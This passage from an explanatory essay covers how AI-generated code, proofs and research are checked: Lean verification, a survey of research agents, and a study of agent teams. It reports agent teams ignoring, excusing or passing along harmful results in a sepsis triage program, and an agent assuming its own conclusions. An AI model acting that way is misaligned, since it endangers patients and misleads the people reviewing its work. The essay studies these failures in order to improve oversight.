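This oversight took little time. Three of the modules needed about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. For FrodoKEM alone, Philipp compares six hours of supervision with the roughly six weeks that a junior developer needed for a similar implementation and proof. That is a factor of about 40, or 20 after counting extra review and preparation. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative. It also covers only the effort of finding faults that some layer could detect, since nobody knows how many remain.

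Checks can also improve the specification. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the specification for their documents and payments service, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The verifier that began with the specification alone raised that question in 8 of 10 runs. Neither the builder nor a verifier that saw the code from the start ever raised it. An early question like this is easy to act on because the company can answer it before anyone writes the retry code.

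### Mathematics checked in Lean

In mathematics, a single check can settle whether a proof is correct, and recent checks have been quick. РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, a Ukrainian news report, says that on 18 October 2026 OpenAI's AI produced the final proof of the local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, and that a version checked in Lean followed the next day. Larger projects take longer. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Anthropic's agents needed 11 days to turn the known proof of that theorem into 13 million lines of Lean.

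Only a machine can check some of these proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026 is about 17 million lines long. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit behind Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after it was announced. The kernel, the small part of Lean that does the checking, exists in several versions written in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be present in the others. The case for independent versions is stronger here than in most settings, because people can compare the kernels' results on the same proof and investigate any disagreement.

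The proof checker's guarantee covers the Lean proof but not the paper that people read. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a workflow in which a model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model, and the model then wrote the Lean versions. The proof checker is independent of the model, but no independent step compares the manuscripts with the Lean code.

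A Lean proof may not match the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the paper. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore holds if Hansen is right, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's method can't rely on the Lean check to verify it.

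Expert reading is slower and less reliable than Lean, but it can show whether the statement is the intended one, what the main idea is and where else it might work, which Lean does not. A result can therefore be certain within a day and still take a long time to become useful. When an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, OpenAI (2026) had outside mathematicians check the proof, and they wrote a companion paper. For the local smoothing proof, the outside experts OpenAI consulted recommended publishing the AI's material so that any mathematician could study it, according to Kopalnia Wiedzy's Polish article *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*

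Formal libraries may shorten that wait, at least for later proofs. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how the start-up Axiom Math used agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. The hard part was keeping the definitions consistent, since each result builds on earlier ones. A new proof can then cite a checked result instead of proving it again. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by TechRadar, concludes from the Fermat project that such machine-written proofs are now robust enough to build on.

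### Research by AI agents

Empirical research has no equivalent of Lean. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys AI systems that carry out research, mainly in machine learning, and ranks checks in eight tiers by how sound they are and how hard it is for an agent to pass them without being right. From strongest to weakest, the tiers are proof checkers, executable tests, physical measurements and simulators, citations, learned reward models, human experts, agreement among agents, and a model's own judgement. Ding and colleagues conclude that agents are most active where checks are weakest.

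Their counts show that outsiders can verify little. Of 24 systems, 83 per cent released their code, but only 38 per cent released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38 per cent reported any check that their ideas were new. In nine systems, results fed back into the next step. Seven of these chose that step using an internal score or an automated reviewer, and one gave no evidence of how its loop worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020 that predates language-model agents, used an outside measurement.

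These figures come from a small sample, and one person did most of the coding. A second coder, who saw only the abstracts of ten papers, agreed with the first on 90 per cent of the entries about released material but on only half of those about system autonomy. The survey did not test whether the released code runs.

The general claim about where agents are active is harder to assess than the counts. Ding and colleagues placed fields in tiers by judgement, and their 24 systems don't include the theorem provers that would fill the top tier. Within the sample, 17 systems ran experiments and 18 analysed results, but only 10 generated ideas, so more systems worked on the stages with better checks. The literature search ended in June 2026, and OpenAI has since released 719 mathematical manuscripts, according to Mehta. That is a lot of activity in a field with the best checks available. The claim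 fits open-ended research better than AI research as a whole.

Checks on open-ended research have problems with every property. In one evaluation cited by Ding and colleagues, model judges scored below 55 per cent accuracy and were worst at verifying evidence. Novelty checks compare one idea at a time with earlier work, so they can't reveal that a thousand "new" ideas all resemble each other. When a team of agents fails, current methods identify the step that caused the failure only about 14 per cent of the time, which leaves people with little to act on. Ratings are also poor predictors of how ideas turn out. In work by Si and colleagues, expert reviewers rated an AI system's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the advantage did not last once people carried the ideas out.

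An experiment described in R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* used a better check. Its organisers took research questions from two unpublished papers, kept the findings off the web, and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers then scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They knew the problem in depth, which made them unusually good judges, though perhaps not neutral ones. Such reviewers are available only when somebody has already done the research, so this setup can evaluate agents but can't check their work on new questions.

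The order of the tiers isn't enough to decide which check to buy, because it combines oracle strength with independence and leaves out scope. Human experts are in the sixth tier and proof checkers in the first, yet a human reviewer caught Philipp's agent assuming its own conclusions. A company that already has tests may gain more from a few hours of expert reading than from another check in a higher tier.

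### Who is responsible for checking

Several checks can all work as designed and still leave a fault that nobody considers their responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of cooperating agents. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. These goals conflict, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With 28 cases among 100 patients, the program has to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brings the average to $1,445 a patient.

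A single agent usually put more weight on safety than a team of the same model, made up of a manager that split the work and eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, 3 points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on another task, would not have predicted these results.

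Adding review did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. This brought the teams close to the single agent on both tasks, except for one model on the news task.

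The run records suggest why teams and single agents differed. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and when they saw a harmful result they more often ignored it, excused it or left it to someone else. On the sepsis task, whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it explained 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. The safety document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of the work.

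The 84 per cent figure is a statistical association based on a language model's reading of the records. That model knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced what it found. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were versions of Claude. But the finding that an agent with authority often closed the gap, while reviewers didn't reliably do so, doesn't depend on this explanation, because it comes from comparing the configurations directly.

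For the payment company, this means somebody has to be responsible for ensuring that no customer pays twice. If one agent writes retries, another writes refunds and a reviewer approves each part, all three can do their jobs and the service can still refund a retried payment twice. Whoever is responsible would run the whole service and check the customer's balance.

However, the safety lead's power to make repairs conflicts with one of Sion and April's principles. They would forbid a verifier to repair what it checks, because that makes it a second builder with the same interest in seeing the work pass. This power makes the lead's findings easy to act on but reduces its independence. The company could have both by letting a lead test and repair the service during development, then giving the finished version to a verifier that can't change it.

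### One trust score or separate evidence

Sion and April leave a single score for each change out of their reports for lack of an empirical basis, although people who have to decide on hundreds of changes would like one. The Harvard chapter also rejects treating trust as one score. Ding and colleagues argue that a research system has a profile of trustworthiness, because different checks support different claims. They warn that the best-supported claim can make the others seem more credible. For example, a measurement may confirm that a chemical reaction happened, and readers may then also accept the agent's untested explanation of why.

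Averaging scores can hide a serious failure. If a payment service scores 100 on nine requirements and 0 on handling retries, its average is 90, which looks good enough to release. Changing the weights doesn't fix this, because no number of correct refunds makes up for retries that charge people twice.

But a single number can be the probability of a stated outcome rather than an average, with Bayes' rule used to combine the evidence. In the layered example, the odds that a change is good start at 800 to 200, or 4. Passing the tests multiplies them by 0.95/0.40, or 2.375, and passing the review multiplies them by 0.90/0.50, or 1.8. The resulting odds of 17.1 are equivalent to a probability of 94.5 per cent, which matches the 684 good changes among 724.

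This calculation needs the review's error rates on changes that have already passed the tests. If the review tends to miss the same faults as the tests, its factor is 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, and the probability falls to 92 per cent. Sion and April's objection is therefore more about missing data than principle. A company that tracks the outcomes of thousands of similar changes can estimate these factors and check whether its probabilities are right, but it has no comparable record for a new encryption scheme or a one-off payment system.

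If no check has examined simultaneous retries on different servers, there is no verdict on them to include in the score. The company can add a guess at the risk, but readers can't tell from a score of 94.5 per cent whether it did. A separate report can list simultaneous retries as not verified.

The choice between a single score and separate results for each requirement depends on the decision the company is making. It needs a ranking to decide which 72 of 724 changes engineers should read, and a rough score is enough for that because a mistake only sends an engineer to the wrong change. To decide whether to charge real cards, it needs to know which requirements have failed and which nobody has checked. It can use both if any failed requirement blocks the release regardless of the score.

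Separate reports take time to read. At five minutes each, reports on 724 changes would take 60 hours. Sion and April note that nobody has yet tested whether their kind of report leads to better release decisions than an ordinary pass or fail. The payment company could test this by giving some engineers the full report and others only the score for changes with known faults, then counting how many faulty changes each group releases.
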